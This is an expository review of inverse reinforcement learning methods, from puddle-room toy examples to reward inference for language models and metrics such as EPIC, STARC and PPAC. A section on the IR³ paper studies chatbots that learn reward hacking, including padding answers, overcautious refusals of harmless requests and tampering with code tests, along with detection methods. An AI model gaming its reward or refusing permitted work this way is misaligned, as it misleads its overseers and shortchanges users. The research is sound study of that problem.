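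The bound can also be very loose when the demonstrator has false beliefs about the transition probabilities. With five actions, rewards no larger than 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the KL term can be up to 1,000 times the error in those beliefs.

In Hong and colleagues' experiments, estimates improved steadily as the observer's model of the demonstrator became more accurate. Their simulated demonstrators underestimated randomness, discounted too steeply or were still learning the task. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game, who tended to crash early because they misjudged gravity. As the model moved from a near-optimal pilot towards a copy of these players, the estimate of the landing pad's position improved. But unlike the noisy machine example, each experiment had only one unknown number, so the error could not shift to another weight.

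### Rationality that varies by state

A demonstrator may be careful in some places and careless in others. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, therefore replaces the single measure of consistency with a function β(s) of the state:

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σₜ β(sₜ) r(sₜ))

With one demonstrator, the data determine only the product of β and r. A puddle worth −2 to a careful robot looks the same as a puddle worth −4 to a robot half as careful around water. Lerner assumes that several people share a reward but are careless in different places.

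Even this isn't always enough. If the features only divide the states into separate regions, doubling the reward in a region and halving everyone's β there changes no predictions. The observer then needs a further assumption about β, such as a prior that keeps it close to 1. Lerner reports one preliminary grid test, in which the model recovered parameters from trajectories it had generated itself. Lerner did not run the planned experiments with human data.

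### Learning without an optimal demonstrator

Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, make no assumption about how a demonstrator chooses. Instead, the observer declares how far each demonstrator's return may fall short of the best possible return. A reward is feasible if, for every demonstrator k,

best possible return − return of demonstrator k ≤ εₖ

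where εₖ is the declared limit. Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1, so that the limits have a fixed scale. Each new demonstrator can only shrink the feasible set or leave it unchanged.

The same idea applies to the weights in the puddle room if they are non-negative and sum to 1. Suppose a robot always takes C, which is never the best route, and the observer declares a limit of 0.5. C is worse than A by w₁, so w₁ can be at most 0.5. C is worse than B by 2w₂ − w₁, so w₁ must be at least 0.5. The weights are therefore equal, although the observer never saw a good route. With a limit of 0.6, w₁ could be anywhere between 0.47 and 0.6.

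Kim and colleagues prove that the rewards that make the true optimal policy optimal can be recovered accurately in two cases. In the first, some mixture of the demonstrators is nearly optimal and the declared limits on their shortfalls are small. In the second, the demonstrators may all be poor, but they fail in sufficiently different ways and the limits are close to their actual shortfalls. Both results assume that the limits don't exclude the true reward. Since a constant reward satisfies every limit, the method picks the feasible reward under which the demonstrators most outperform a baseline policy that the observer believes is much worse.

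They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, using 100 trajectories from each demonstrator. The table shows how far the truly optimal policy falls short under the inferred reward, where 0 is best.

| Demonstrators | Feasible set | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One, who knows one portal | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| Twenty, who each know a different portal | 0.043 | 0.550 |
| Twenty, who know from 1 to all 20 portals | 0.002 | 0.330 |

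Maximum entropy learned almost nothing from additional demonstrators who each knew one portal, because most of them ignored any given portal and the method treated their detours as preferences. Kim and colleagues set the method's measure of consistency to 1 for every demonstrator, so the test doesn't show how well it would do if that value were fitted separately for each. The feasible-set method also did better in a small language-model test with five demonstrators who each knew one arithmetic tool.

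The declared limits replace the model of choice, and an observer may have no good way to set them. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and lowering them gradually while checking performance. This could go wrong in the puddle room, where the robot that always takes C falls short by 1 if the true weights are 1/3 for steps and 2/3 for puddles. Lowering its limit from 1 to 0.5 excludes those weights and leaves only equal weights, and no weights fit a limit below 0.5. An observer who lowered the limit as far as the data allowed would therefore infer equal weights, whatever the true weights were.

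## Step-level rewards recovered from language-model demonstrations

Wrong transition probabilities can ruin a reward inferred from a robot's behaviour, but this risk does not arise when the agent writes text. A language model builds an answer one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is always the current state with that token added, so the observer knows the dynamics exactly. An answer is a trajectory, and an example answer written by a person or a stronger language model is a demonstration.

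When each action has only one possible outcome, the original and causal maximum-entropy models are equivalent. An observer who can run the language model can read off the probability of every token, and so does not need to estimate the policy from samples.

But text makes it harder to assign rewards to individual steps. In the puddle room, different routes went through the same kinds of floor, which helped separate the rewards. Each state of a text contains its whole history, so two answers share states only up to the first token where they differ. After that, comparing them can't separate one token's reward from its neighbours' unless the observer assumes that similar tokens in similar contexts have similar rewards. Some such assumption is implicit in a neural network.

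Long texts also make the sum over all trajectories impossible to compute. With 100,000 possible tokens at each step, there are 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible answers of 1,000 tokens. The only reward may come at the end, when a program checks the final answer. GRPO, a common training method, samples several answers to a question and gives every token in an answer the same credit, based on how that answer's score compares with the group's average. Like spreading a trajectory's value evenly over regions, this gives a pointless detour in a correct answer as much credit as the step that solved the problem.

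### Fine-tuning as reward inference

Developers often train a language model on demonstrations by *supervised fine-tuning*, which adjusts the model to make the demonstrated tokens more probable. This is behaviour cloning, and Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Beyond Imitation* that it is also a form of IRL.

A language model computes a number for each possible next token and turns these numbers into probabilities. Call the numbers Q(s, a), and let s′ be the text after adding token a. As in the causal-entropy model, log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Without discounting, the reward is Q(s, a) − V(s′), so

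r(s, a) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′)

The last two terms are shaping, so along a demonstration they cancel except for the first and last V. The last is zero because nothing follows the end of the text. That leaves

Σ r(sₜ, aₜ) − V(s₀) = Σ log π(aₜ | sₜ)

Fine-tuning maximises the right-hand side. Without discounting or an extra penalty on the rewards, the left-hand side is the objective of IQ-Learn, an IRL method. The left-hand side is also the maximum-entropy log-likelihood, because V(s₀) equals log Z.

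Fitting an unrestricted reward to text leads to the same policy as copying the text. The shaping ambiguity remains, so many rewards fit equally well. Adding the same number to every Q in a state changes V but not the probabilities. The demonstrations do determine the difference between the total rewards of two answers to the same prompt, which equals the difference in their log-probabilities. How each total divides among the tokens depends on V.

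Li and colleagues avoid choosing V by using log π(a | s) as the token reward. This reward differs from r only by a shaping term, so the same policies remain optimal. It is also Lazzati and Metelli's centroid, so it is an advantage rather than an immediate reward.

Log-probabilities are never positive, so every extra token lowers the total, and an agent trained on them learns to stop early. To counter this, Li and colleagues subtract the log-probability under a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning:

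token reward = log π_final(a | s) − log π_halfway(a | s)

The reward measures what the model learned in the second half of its fine-tuning. A token whose probability rose from 30 to 60 per cent over that period gets 0.69, and one whose probability fell from 4 to 2 per cent gets −0.69. A token whose probability was 99 per cent at both the halfway point and the end gets about 0, even if the whole answer depends on it.

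Unlike shaping, this subtraction changes the totals of different answers by different amounts, so it may change which policies are optimal. Li and colleagues prove that if training raises the total of these rewards by m, the true return rises by at least m − 2Hε, where H is the maximum number of tokens and ε is the largest error in any token's reward. If H is 1,000 and ε is 0.01, the guaranteed rise is m − 20. Another of their theorems bounds the reward's error in terms of the policy's error, but it assumes a penalty on rewards that the equivalence with fine-tuning leaves out.

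They fine-tuned four models with four to eight billion parameters on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained them further with the token rewards. GPT-4o compared the models' answers after this further training with their answers after fine-tuning alone, on three sets of prompts. The table gives the average percentage of wins, where 50 means no improvement.

| Reward used in further training | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
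|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token by token | 61.9 | 57.4 | 60.3 | 64.1 |
| Same total, given at the end | 59.7 | 54.8 | 47.9 | 62.7 |
| Token by token, with shaping removed | 59.3 | 55.3 | 52.7 | 60.6 |
| Token by token, no halfway copy | 47.4 | 45.7 | 42.5 | 49.2 |

Without the halfway copy, further training made all four models worse. Removing the shaping term also hurt performance, although in theory it shouldn't change which policy is best. Li and colleagues attribute this to noise in V.

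Token-by-token rewards beat a single reward at the end for every model. A token can't affect the rewards of the tokens before it, so under the basic learning rule both versions push the model in the same direction on average, but the token-by-token version has less noise. The better results therefore aren't evidence that the rewards fell on the right tokens.

### Learning what good reasoning looks like

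*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a separate network, a *critic*, to score the reasoning on questions with a definite answer. For each token, the critic estimates the probability D that the token belongs to a good answer, and the reward is log D − log(1 − D). Training alternates between the critic and the model that writes the answers.

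A critic trained to tell expert answers from the model's own could do so by their style. The researchers therefore count the model's answers as good when they reach the same final answer as the demonstration. The bad examples are model answers that reach a different one and demonstrations containing deliberate errors. In a test on grade-school maths, sorting the model's answers this way raised accuracy from 31 to 56 per cent, and the correlation between reward and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.47. The method uses no external checker, but the demonstrations' final answers in effect serve as an answer key.

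The critic can score the last token only, every fifteenth token or every token. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B.

| Training signal | Grade-school maths (GSM8K) | Mixed subjects (MMLU-Pro) | Medical exams (MedReason) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | 71.1 | 49.7 | 70.8 |
| Critic, last token | 85.6 | 49.1 | 71.2 |
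| Critic, every 15 tokens | 78.1 | 46.9 | 70.6 |
| Critic, every token | 64.2 | 45.6 | 70.3 |
| Known correct answers | 88.0 | 53.0 | 74.6 |

Scoring only the last token beat fine-tuning in seven of the nine combinations of model and task, but outside grade-school maths the gains were within the margin of error. Average results got worse as the critic scored more often, which Fanconi and colleagues attribute to noise from the critic's mistakes on individual tokens. Their training method also discards most of the step-level detail, because it averages the scores within each answer and gives every token the same credit.

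*rePIRL* combines a learned step reward with the correctness of the final answer. Its demonstrations are four Claude 3.7 Sonnet solutions to each of 7,000 maths and 7,000 coding problems. The learned reward has a weight of 0.05 or 0.1, compared with 1 for correctness. The table gives average accuracy on five maths and two coding tests.

| Method | Maths, 3B model | Coding, 3B model | Maths, 4B model | Coding, 4B model |
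|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 28.4 | 22.5 | 30.5 | 34.0 |
| Copying the demonstrations | 20.6 | 21.4 | 25.7 | 31.5 |
| Correctness only (RLOO) | 31.7 | 24.1 | 38.4 | 35.5 |
| Step rewards inferred from correctness (PRIME) | 29.9 | 25.2 | 39.3 | 31.1 |
| Correctness plus learned step reward | 33.5 | 27.7 | 41.6 | 39.8 |

The maths results are weaker than they look. On the 3B model, about three quarters of the lead over RLOO comes from solving two more of the 30 problems in the AIME 2024 competition. These scores also come from always choosing the most probable token. When the models instead sampled 16 answers to each problem, the lead over the best alternative shrank to 0.7 points for the 3B model and 1.0 for the 4B model.

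The demonstrations may not explain the improvement either. The full method adds the model's own correct answers to the demonstrations when it trains the reward. Without those answers, the 3B model averaged 31.7 in maths, the same as with correctness alone.

### Finding the mistake

A step reward can be used to rank whole answers even if its values for single steps are unreliable, because averaging hides many errors. Fanconi and colleagues generated 16 answers to each question with each trained model and chose the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random choice in 26 of 27 cases. The largest gain, 17.4 points, was for a model that had been damaged by training with token-level scores. Choosing answers with the reward learned in *rePIRL* also beat a majority vote on AIME 2024, but nobody tested whether that reward could locate errors.

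Fanconi and colleagues tested whether the recovered rewards could locate errors. They took correct solutions to grade-school maths problems and changed one number or arithmetic sign in the reasoning, leaving the final answer unchanged. They then guessed that the error was where the reward dropped most from one token to the next. When every token had a score, the guess was within one token of the error in 48 to 66 per cent of cases, depending on the model, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. Their headline figure of 86.1 per cent is less impressive, because it counts guesses up to seven tokens from the error, and chance would give 56 per cent.

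The critics can therefore locate wrong numbers and flipped signs, but their training data contained the same kinds of error. For mistakes that models make on their own, the researchers show only examples.

The evidence for the rewards derived from fine-tuning is a single example. Li and colleagues changed 5 × 1.2 to 5 × 2.2 in a calculation of overtime pay, and the wrong digit received a low reward while most other tokens kept their rewards. An advantage suits this task in principle because it should drop where the reasoning goes wrong, but not at later steps that follow correctly from the mistake. It can also drop at harmless choices of wording. If five phrases are equally suitable and equally likely, each has a probability of 20 per cent and a log-probability of −1.6. Subtracting the halfway copy's log-probability removes this penalty only if that copy also gave the phrases equal probabilities.

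A fairer test of all these rewards would be to have people mark the first mistake in answers that models got wrong by themselves, and then compare those marks with the drops in reward.

### Dividing the credit for a correct answer

If the observer already knows the correct answer, there is no reward to infer, only credit to divide. Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *RREDCoT*, adapt RUDDER's idea of crediting changes in the predicted return, and use the language model itself as the predictor. Their method also needs a reference solution. It works as follows:

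1. Split the reasoning at line breaks, then merge neighbouring pieces where the model was least uncertain about what to write, until the desired number of segments remains.
2. After each segment, calculate how probable the correct answer would be if the model stopped reasoning there. Also calculate how probable the reference solution would be as a continuation.
3. Credit each segment with the changes in these two probabilities, and rescale the credits.

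The model only evaluates existing texts, so it doesn't need to generate new ones. Suppose the probability of the correct answer starts at 10 per cent and is 15, 60 and 55 per cent after three successive segments. Ignoring the reference solution, the segments receive credits of 5, 45 and −5 percentage points. Using the reference solution adds credit for progress that doesn't yet make the final answer easy to guess.

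One of RUDDER's guarantees is that the same policies remain optimal. This requires the credits to add up to the original reward, so the rescaling weakens the guarantee. In their main experiment, the researchers divided each credit by the sum of the credits' absolute values. In the example, this gives 0.09, 0.82 and −0.09, which add up to 0.82 instead of 1.

They trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps on maths problems, allowing up to 25,000 tokens per answer. Their method beat GRPO on four of five tests, including AIME 2024 (90.8 per cent against 85.0) and MATH500 (82.3 against 80.4). It lost to GRPO on AIME 2025, scoring 58.3 against 60.0. It needed one and a half to two times as much computation as GRPO.

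To check the credits, Ielanskyi and colleagues restarted the model from many points in its reasoning and counted how often it then answered correctly. This took 100 hours on a graphics processor for 30 questions. The credits agreed fairly well with these success rates, especially late in the reasoning, which is evidence that they track progress towards the correct answer. A sudden loss of progress could help to locate an error, but the data had no marked errors with which to test this. Two other methods in the comparison, which measure how much each segment influenced the text that followed, agreed mostly with each other. The researchers suspect that attention weights have the same weakness, which would count against using attention to divide rewards, as Verma and Metcalf do.

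The credits can be misleading when a problem has several very different solutions. If the model starts a good approach that differs from the reference solution, the reference becomes less probable, and the segment may lose credit for a useful step.

### What was a trained model rewarded for?

Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a network that learns from human preferences to score whole responses. A chatbot may then learn *reward hacking*, which means getting high scores without giving better answers, for instance by padding them. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, try to recover the reward by comparing the chatbot's responses with those of the same model before this training. Under the usual training objective, the best policy is

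π_after(τ) ∝ π_before(τ) exp(R(τ)/β)

where β sets how strongly training discourages change. With β = 1, if training made one response three times as likely and another half as likely, their rewards differ by ln 6 = 1.79.

The observer needs only samples from both models. A new network sees one response from the trained model and four from the earlier one, gives each a score R, and learns to pick out the trained model's response with probability

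exp(Rᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Rⱼ)

The earlier model's probabilities and the sum over all possible responses cancel out of this formula. The formula determines the scores up to a constant for each prompt, and the scores apply to whole responses rather than individual tokens.

The next step splits the reward into parts. Just before its final calculation, the network has summarised the response as a list of numbers, h, and the reward is a weighted sum of these. A *sparse autoencoder*, a second network, learns a large dictionary of directions dᵢ and approximates each h by adding up a few of them in amounts fᵢ. If w is the list of final weights, then

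R ≈ Σᵢ ωᵢ fᵢ + constant, where ωᵢ = w·dᵢ

This is also a weighted sum of components, but they come from the fitted reward, whereas in GRACE a language model writes them as code.

To find the parts responsible for hacking, the observer supplies about 100 to 500 responses known to be hacked. The method flags a part if it raises the reward on these responses by at least two standard deviations more than usual. GPT-4o then describes each flagged part based on the text that activates it most strongly. For a chatbot rewarded for length, there were 22 flagged parts, which covered elaboration, repetition, unnecessary caveats and padded lists. For an overcautious chatbot, there were 19, which covered refusals, hedging and stock safety phrases.

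Beigi and colleagues checked the reconstruction by training Llama-2-7B with five known reward models. The rank correlation between the recovered and true rewards ranged from 0.81 to 0.89, although they claim in their introduction that it was at least 0.89 in every case. New models trained on the recovered rewards won 46 to 49 per cent of comparisons with the originals, close to the 50 per cent expected if they were equally good.

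To detect hacked responses, they used the total from the flagged parts. A randomly chosen hacked response had a higher total than a randomly chosen clean one 86 to 91 per cent of the time. Simple rules did much worse on two of the three kinds of hacking, but on padding they scored 79 per cent, compared with 88 for the total. Penalising the flagged parts in further training cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4 to 8.2 per cent, while refusals of harmful ones rose slightly, from 89.8 to 91.2. This training result is better evidence that the parts affect behaviour as expected than GPT-4o's descriptions are.

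All three kinds of hacking were known in advance, and the method needs examples of each, so the experiments don't show whether it could reveal a kind that nobody expected. They also didn't include a model that tampers with the tests for its own code, which is one of the cases the researchers use to motivate their work. The formula also assumes that training worked perfectly. If training accidentally changes a chatbot's style, the recovered reward will favor the new style as if training had rewarded it.

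### Weighing honesty against kindness

Researchers can also choose the components in advance from a theory of human behaviour. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, use a model of polite speech that psychologists had fitted to people. A speaker tastes a friend's cake, privately gives it one to five stars, and chooses among eight descriptions, such as "terrible" or "not amazing". The probability of each description u rises exponentially with

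α [ω_inf U_inf(u) + ω_soc U_soc(u) + ω_pre U_pre(u)]

U_inf is the log-probability that the listener infers the true rating, and U_soc is the number of stars the listener expects after hearing the description. U_pre measures how well the description conveys the balance of honesty and kindness the speaker wants to project. The ω's are the component weights, and α measures how consistently the speaker picks the better description.

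Suppose the cake deserves one star. After hearing "terrible", the listener gives one star a probability of 80 per cent and expects a rating of 1.2 stars. After "not amazing", the probability is 30 per cent and the expected rating is 2.3 stars. "Terrible" scores higher on information by ln(0.8/0.3) = 0.98, and "not amazing" scores higher on kindness by 2.3 − 1.2 = 1.1. If these are the only two components, the speaker prefers "not amazing" when kindness has more than 47 per cent of the weight.

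Murthy and colleagues gave such scenes to language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and fitted the weights by Bayesian inference. Versions that reason before answering put more weight on information and less on kindness. Instructions to be informative or kind shifted the weights in the expected directions, but further than the same instructions shift them in people. They also followed eight training runs of smaller open models, one for each combination of two base models, two sets of feedback and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training, and the base model seemed to affect them more than the feedback or the method did.

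Each choice here is a single answer to a multiple-choice question, so there is no credit to divide among steps. The fitted weights predicted held-out answers from the commercial models with an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for randomly chosen weights, which are a weak baseline. The list of components may also be incomplete. For example, a model that avoids blunt words out of habit would appear to give weight to the baker's feelings. A researcher could test for this by asking for the same judgement in a scene where the baker will never hear it.

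## How the methods compare

Murthy and colleagues judged their weights by how well the weights predicted new answers, Mehrdad and colleagues scored MO-IRL by the true cost of the movements it planned, and Li and colleagues trained new models on their recovered reward. These tests can give different results. A comparison can measure the error in the weights, the error in predicted behaviour, the performance of a policy trained on the recovered reward, or that performance after the environment changes.

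Suppose someone closes route C in the puddle room, and the robot's true weights are 1 and 2. In a new room, the robot can take either eight dry steps or four steps with one puddle. The table compares three estimates, with each loss measured by the robot's true reward.

| Estimated w₁, w₂ | Error in the weights | Predicted chance of B (true: 88%) | Loss in the puddle room | Loss in the new room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
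| 2, 4 | 2.2 | 98% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2, 1.2 | 1.1 | 88% | 0 | 2 |
| 1.1, 1.0 | 1.0 | 45% | 2 | 0 |

Weights of 2 and 4 have the largest error but cause no loss in either room, because doubling both weights changes only how consistent the robot seems. Weights of 0.2 and 1.2 predict the choice between A and B exactly, but a planner using them takes the wrong path in the new room. Skalse points out that which error matters depends on whether the observer wants to imitate the agent or understand it.

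### A distance between rewards

Most researchers test a reward by training a policy on it. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, give two reasons not to rely on this test. Training can fail even when the reward is right, and a wrong reward can produce the right behaviour. For example, a person may prefer A to B and B to C, while the agent has learned the order A, C, B. The agent still goes to A, but if A becomes unreachable, it goes to C, the person's last choice.

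Their alternative, EPIC, compares two rewards directly. It first adjusts each reward to remove any shaping:

C(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γ r(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γ r(S, A, S′)]

E averages over randomly chosen states S and S′ and actions A. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the two adjusted rewards. It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite rewards.

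The table below uses a floor with dry and wet squares, no discounting, and four equally likely kinds of move. The adjustment adds the average reward for leaving the new square, then subtracts the average for leaving the old one and the overall average. Each cell gives the reward before and after adjustment, for a penalty of 1 per step and 2 per puddle. In the last column, a wet step is penalized half as much if the robot is already wet.

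| Move | Penalty on stepping in | Penalty on stepping out | Half penalty when already wet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry to dry | −1 → 1 | −1 → 1 | −1 → 0.75 |
| Dry to wet | −3 → −1 | −1 → −1 | −3 → −0.75 |
| Wet to dry | −1 → 1 | −3 → 1 | −1 → 0.25 |
| Wet to wet | −3 → −1 | −3 → −1 | −2 → −0.25 |

For example, if the penalty applies on stepping out, a step from dry to wet gives −1 + (−3) − (−1) − (−2) = −1. The rewards that differ only in when the penalty applies become identical, so their distance is 0. The half-penalty reward has a correlation of 0.89 with them and a distance of 0.23 from them.

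*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) lists scale, constant shifts and shaping as the differences that EPIC ignores. Ignoring constant shifts would be a mistake in the puddle room, where raising w₁ from 1 to 3 leaves the adjusted values unchanged but makes the robot switch from B to A. Gleave and colleagues assume that episodes never end, so an observer applying EPIC to the puddle room would have to include the exit as a state where the robot stays forever at no cost.

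Gleave and colleagues prove that the distance limits the loss from planning with the wrong reward, even if the transition probabilities change, but the limit is loose. With a discount factor of 0.99, a distance of 0.1 still allows a loss of at least 160 times the typical size of a reward, which is more than the 100 times that size an agent would collect by earning one typical reward per step.

### Good imitation from a bad reward

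"Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions" tests EPIC in a simulated maze where a ball must get around a wall to reach a goal. Rewards were learned from reward labels, from preferences, and from demonstrations using AIRL, which trains a reward and an imitating policy together. The test also includes a "mirage" reward, designed to match the true one except for a larger reward at an out-of-the-way spot. New policies were then trained on each reward, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. The table gives their average returns under the true reward over nine runs.

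| Reward | EPIC distance from the true reward | Imitating policy | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | – | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| From reward labels | 0.03 | – | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| From preferences | 0.06 | – | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, reward depends on state and action | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
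| Mirage | 0.40 | – | −30.4 | −29.1 |

The policies AIRL learned by imitation did about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on AIRL's rewards failed even in the original maze. Testing only the imitating policies would have missed this failure. In the maze with the moved wall, policies trained on the preference-based reward scored higher than those trained on the true reward. No reward can be more accurate than the true one, so the scores must depend on training as well as on reward accuracy.

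The distance depends on which moves the observer samples. The table uses a mixture of expert and random moves. With random moves alone, the mirage reward's distance was only 0.02, because the ball rarely reached the spot where that reward differs. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) adds that EPIC's adjustment evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where their values can be inaccurate.

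*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) first averages each reward over the next states that an action can produce, then removes shaping, rescales, and measures the distance between the results. The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies identically. A small distance also guarantees a small worst-case loss, relative to the gap between the best and worst policies, and a large distance guarantees a large one. EPIC offers no such guarantee, because it also compares rewards on impossible transitions, and agreement there can hide differences that matter.

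Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the STARC distance had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual loss, compared with 0.78 for EPIC. But a STARC distance applies to only one set of transition probabilities. The two rewards from the slippery-floor example have a distance of zero on that floor, even though they favour opposite directions on a dry one. Estimates from samples can also be far too high. In a simulated arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped version of it, although the correct distance is 0. The estimates still ranked the four rewards tested in the expected order of distance from the true one.

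### Scoring a reward without knowing the true one

EPIC and STARC need the true reward, which observers of real people don't have. A coefficient that appeared in 2026 needs only pairs of trajectories in which one is better than the other. Wang, Ou and colleagues, in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, call it PPAC and calculate it as follows:

1. Estimate an expert's action values from the better trajectories, assuming that they all come from one optimal policy.
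2. Train a policy to copy the worse trajectories.
3. Shift this policy repeatedly towards actions with high expert values, and keep several versions along the way.
4. Run each version from each starting state, and rank the versions by their return under the reward being tested.
5. Calculate the rank correlation between this ranking and the order in which step 3 produced the versions, then average over starting states.

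A score of 1 means the orders always agree. With five versions, swapping two adjacent ones gives 0.9. In a small maze with a locked door, the true reward and a shaped version of it both scored 0.98. Adding a bonus for an irrelevant goal lowered the score to 0.64 when the bonus was small and 0.48 when it was large. A constant reward scored −0.94. An earlier measure that uses only the original pairs gave a perfect score to every reward except the constant one. The results for a simulated running robot were similar.

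Two of the mathematical claims behind PPAC are wrong. In one, Wang and colleagues state that adding a constant to the reward never changes the score. But reversing the sign of a constant reward amounts to adding a constant, and it would reverse every ranking and turn −0.94 into 0.94.

Step 3 doesn't always improve the policy, although they state that it does. Suppose a robot can enter a side room worth 5, or a workshop where one button is worth 10 and the other −10. The copied policy picks a room at random and presses the right button 1 per cent of the time, for an average return of −2.4. The expert always presses the right button, so the expert's values favour the workshop. With the method's step size α set to 10, one update raises visits to the workshop to 62 per cent but correct presses to only 7 per cent, and the average return falls to −3.5. The true reward's high scores suggest that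 the order was mostly right in the two tests, but an observer can't assume this elsewhere.

### Four methods on perfect data

*Inverse Optimal Control for Deterministic Continuous time Nonlinear Systems* compares a residual fit with three other methods: a bilevel method, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, and maximum-margin planning. Each method received one perfect recording of an optimal trajectory and the correct list of cost terms. The three simulated systems were a linear system, a steered unicycle and a flexible rod held at both ends, with 50 random trials for each. The table gives the average error in the weights, followed by the computing time.

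| Method | Linear system | Unicycle | Flexible rod |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bilevel | 0.070 (280 s) | 0.033 (448 s) | 0.034 (95 s) |
| Abbeel and Ng | 0.171 (68 s) | 0.512 (63 s) | 0.892 (9 s) |
| Maximum margin | 0.699 (117 s) | 0.523 (280 s) | 0.971 (15 s) |
| Residual fit | below 0.0001 (4 s) | below 0.0001 (2 s) | below 0.0001 (1 s) |

The residual fit solved no planning problems, while the bilevel method solved 71 to 133 per trial. On the rod, maximum-margin planning had the largest weight error, but its squared trajectory error was only 0.009. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm also got the rod's weights badly wrong, but it closely matched the component totals, which is all it guarantees.

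Johnson and colleagues then added unknown wave-shaped terms to the true cost, so no weights on the listed terms could be exactly right. They used one start and end condition per system and varied the size of the extra terms. When these terms were large, all four methods performed similarly. As the terms shrank, the residual fit kept improving on the linear system and the unicycle, while the other methods levelled off. On the rod, all four levelled off because the planner used to check the results stopped too early.

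These conditions favour the residual fit, since a perfect recording satisfies the fit's equations exactly. Johnson and colleagues did not test wrong dynamics or measurement noise, which residual fits handle badly, so their ranking is weak evidence of how the methods would compare on recordings of people.

### Does closeness to a demonstration need an order?

Some methods reward an agent for staying close to a demonstration, without inferring weights. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (Dong, Omori and Ross, 2026) compares four rules for assigning this reward on 32 benchmarks. In 23 of them, an agent learned from fixed recordings and one demonstration. In the other nine, all robot-arm tasks, it learned by trial and error with two demonstrations.

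The nearest-state rule penalises the distance from the agent's state to the closest state anywhere in the demonstration. The same-stage rule compares states at the same point in time. Optimal transport matches the agent's states to the demonstrated states so that the total distance is as small as possible and every demonstrated state gets an equal share of the matching. Its ordered version pairs only states from similar times. The table gives average scores on nine walking and running datasets with two learning algorithms, IQL and ReBRAC, and average success rates on the arm tasks.

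| Reward | Recordings, IQL | Recordings, ReBRAC | Arm tasks, trial and error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest state | 75.5 | 84.2 | 0% |
| Optimal transport | 73.5 | 83.6 | 44% |
| Optimal transport, ordered | 77.3 | 84.3 | 50% |
| Same stage (smoothed for the arm tasks) | 78.7 | 84.3 | 49% |
| True reward | 78.8 | 88.5 | 21% |

With fixed recordings, the choice of rule made little difference, especially with ReBRAC. For that algorithm, Dong and colleagues tried a grid of settings for each rule and reported the best result, which can't be identified without the true reward. In six maze datasets, the nearest-state rule scored highest. However, as the number of demonstrations increased to 20, the rules that ignore order got worse, while those that use order stayed about the same.

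The nearest-state rule fails in trial-and-error learning because an agent can satisfy it by doing nothing. If a demonstration moves through positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, an agent that stays at 0 is always at a demonstrated position and gets no penalty. The same-stage rule gives that agent penalties of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

Plain optimal transport ignores temporal order and still succeeded 44 per cent of the time, so the results support a weaker claim than Dong and colleagues' conclusion that order is essential in this setting. Optimal transport penalises the idle agent too, because it must pair some of the agent's time with position 4. The reward has to encourage the agent to cover the whole demonstration, and accounting for order then adds a few percentage points to the success rate. The true reward did worse than three of the rules because the agent received it only on success.

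### The same equations in economics

Economists have inferred rewards from sequences of choices since the 1980s, under the name *dynamic discrete choice*. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a review from August 2026, shows that both fields use the causal-entropy equations, with discounting and a scale σ that sets how random the choices are:

V(s) = σ log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/σ)

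π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/σ)

The puddle-room examples set σ to 1. Economists and IRL researchers explain the randomness in choices differently. In the economic model, the agent sees a bonus ε(a) for each action just before choosing, and takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) + ε(a). The observer never sees the bonuses, so perfectly rational choices look random. If the bonuses are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly those above. IRL researchers usually assume that the agent prefers to vary its actions or that it makes mistakes.

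Whether an agent's choices reflect good hidden reasons or mistakes matters to anyone who wants to help it. The choices can't show which explanation is true. If route C is closed to the 7–2–1 robot, the model predicts under both explanations that the robot will take B 78 per cent of the time and A 22 per cent. But if the robot had good hidden reasons for taking C, the closure makes it worse off by 0.11 on average, the fall in V, whereas if those trips were mistakes, its average return rises by 0.17.

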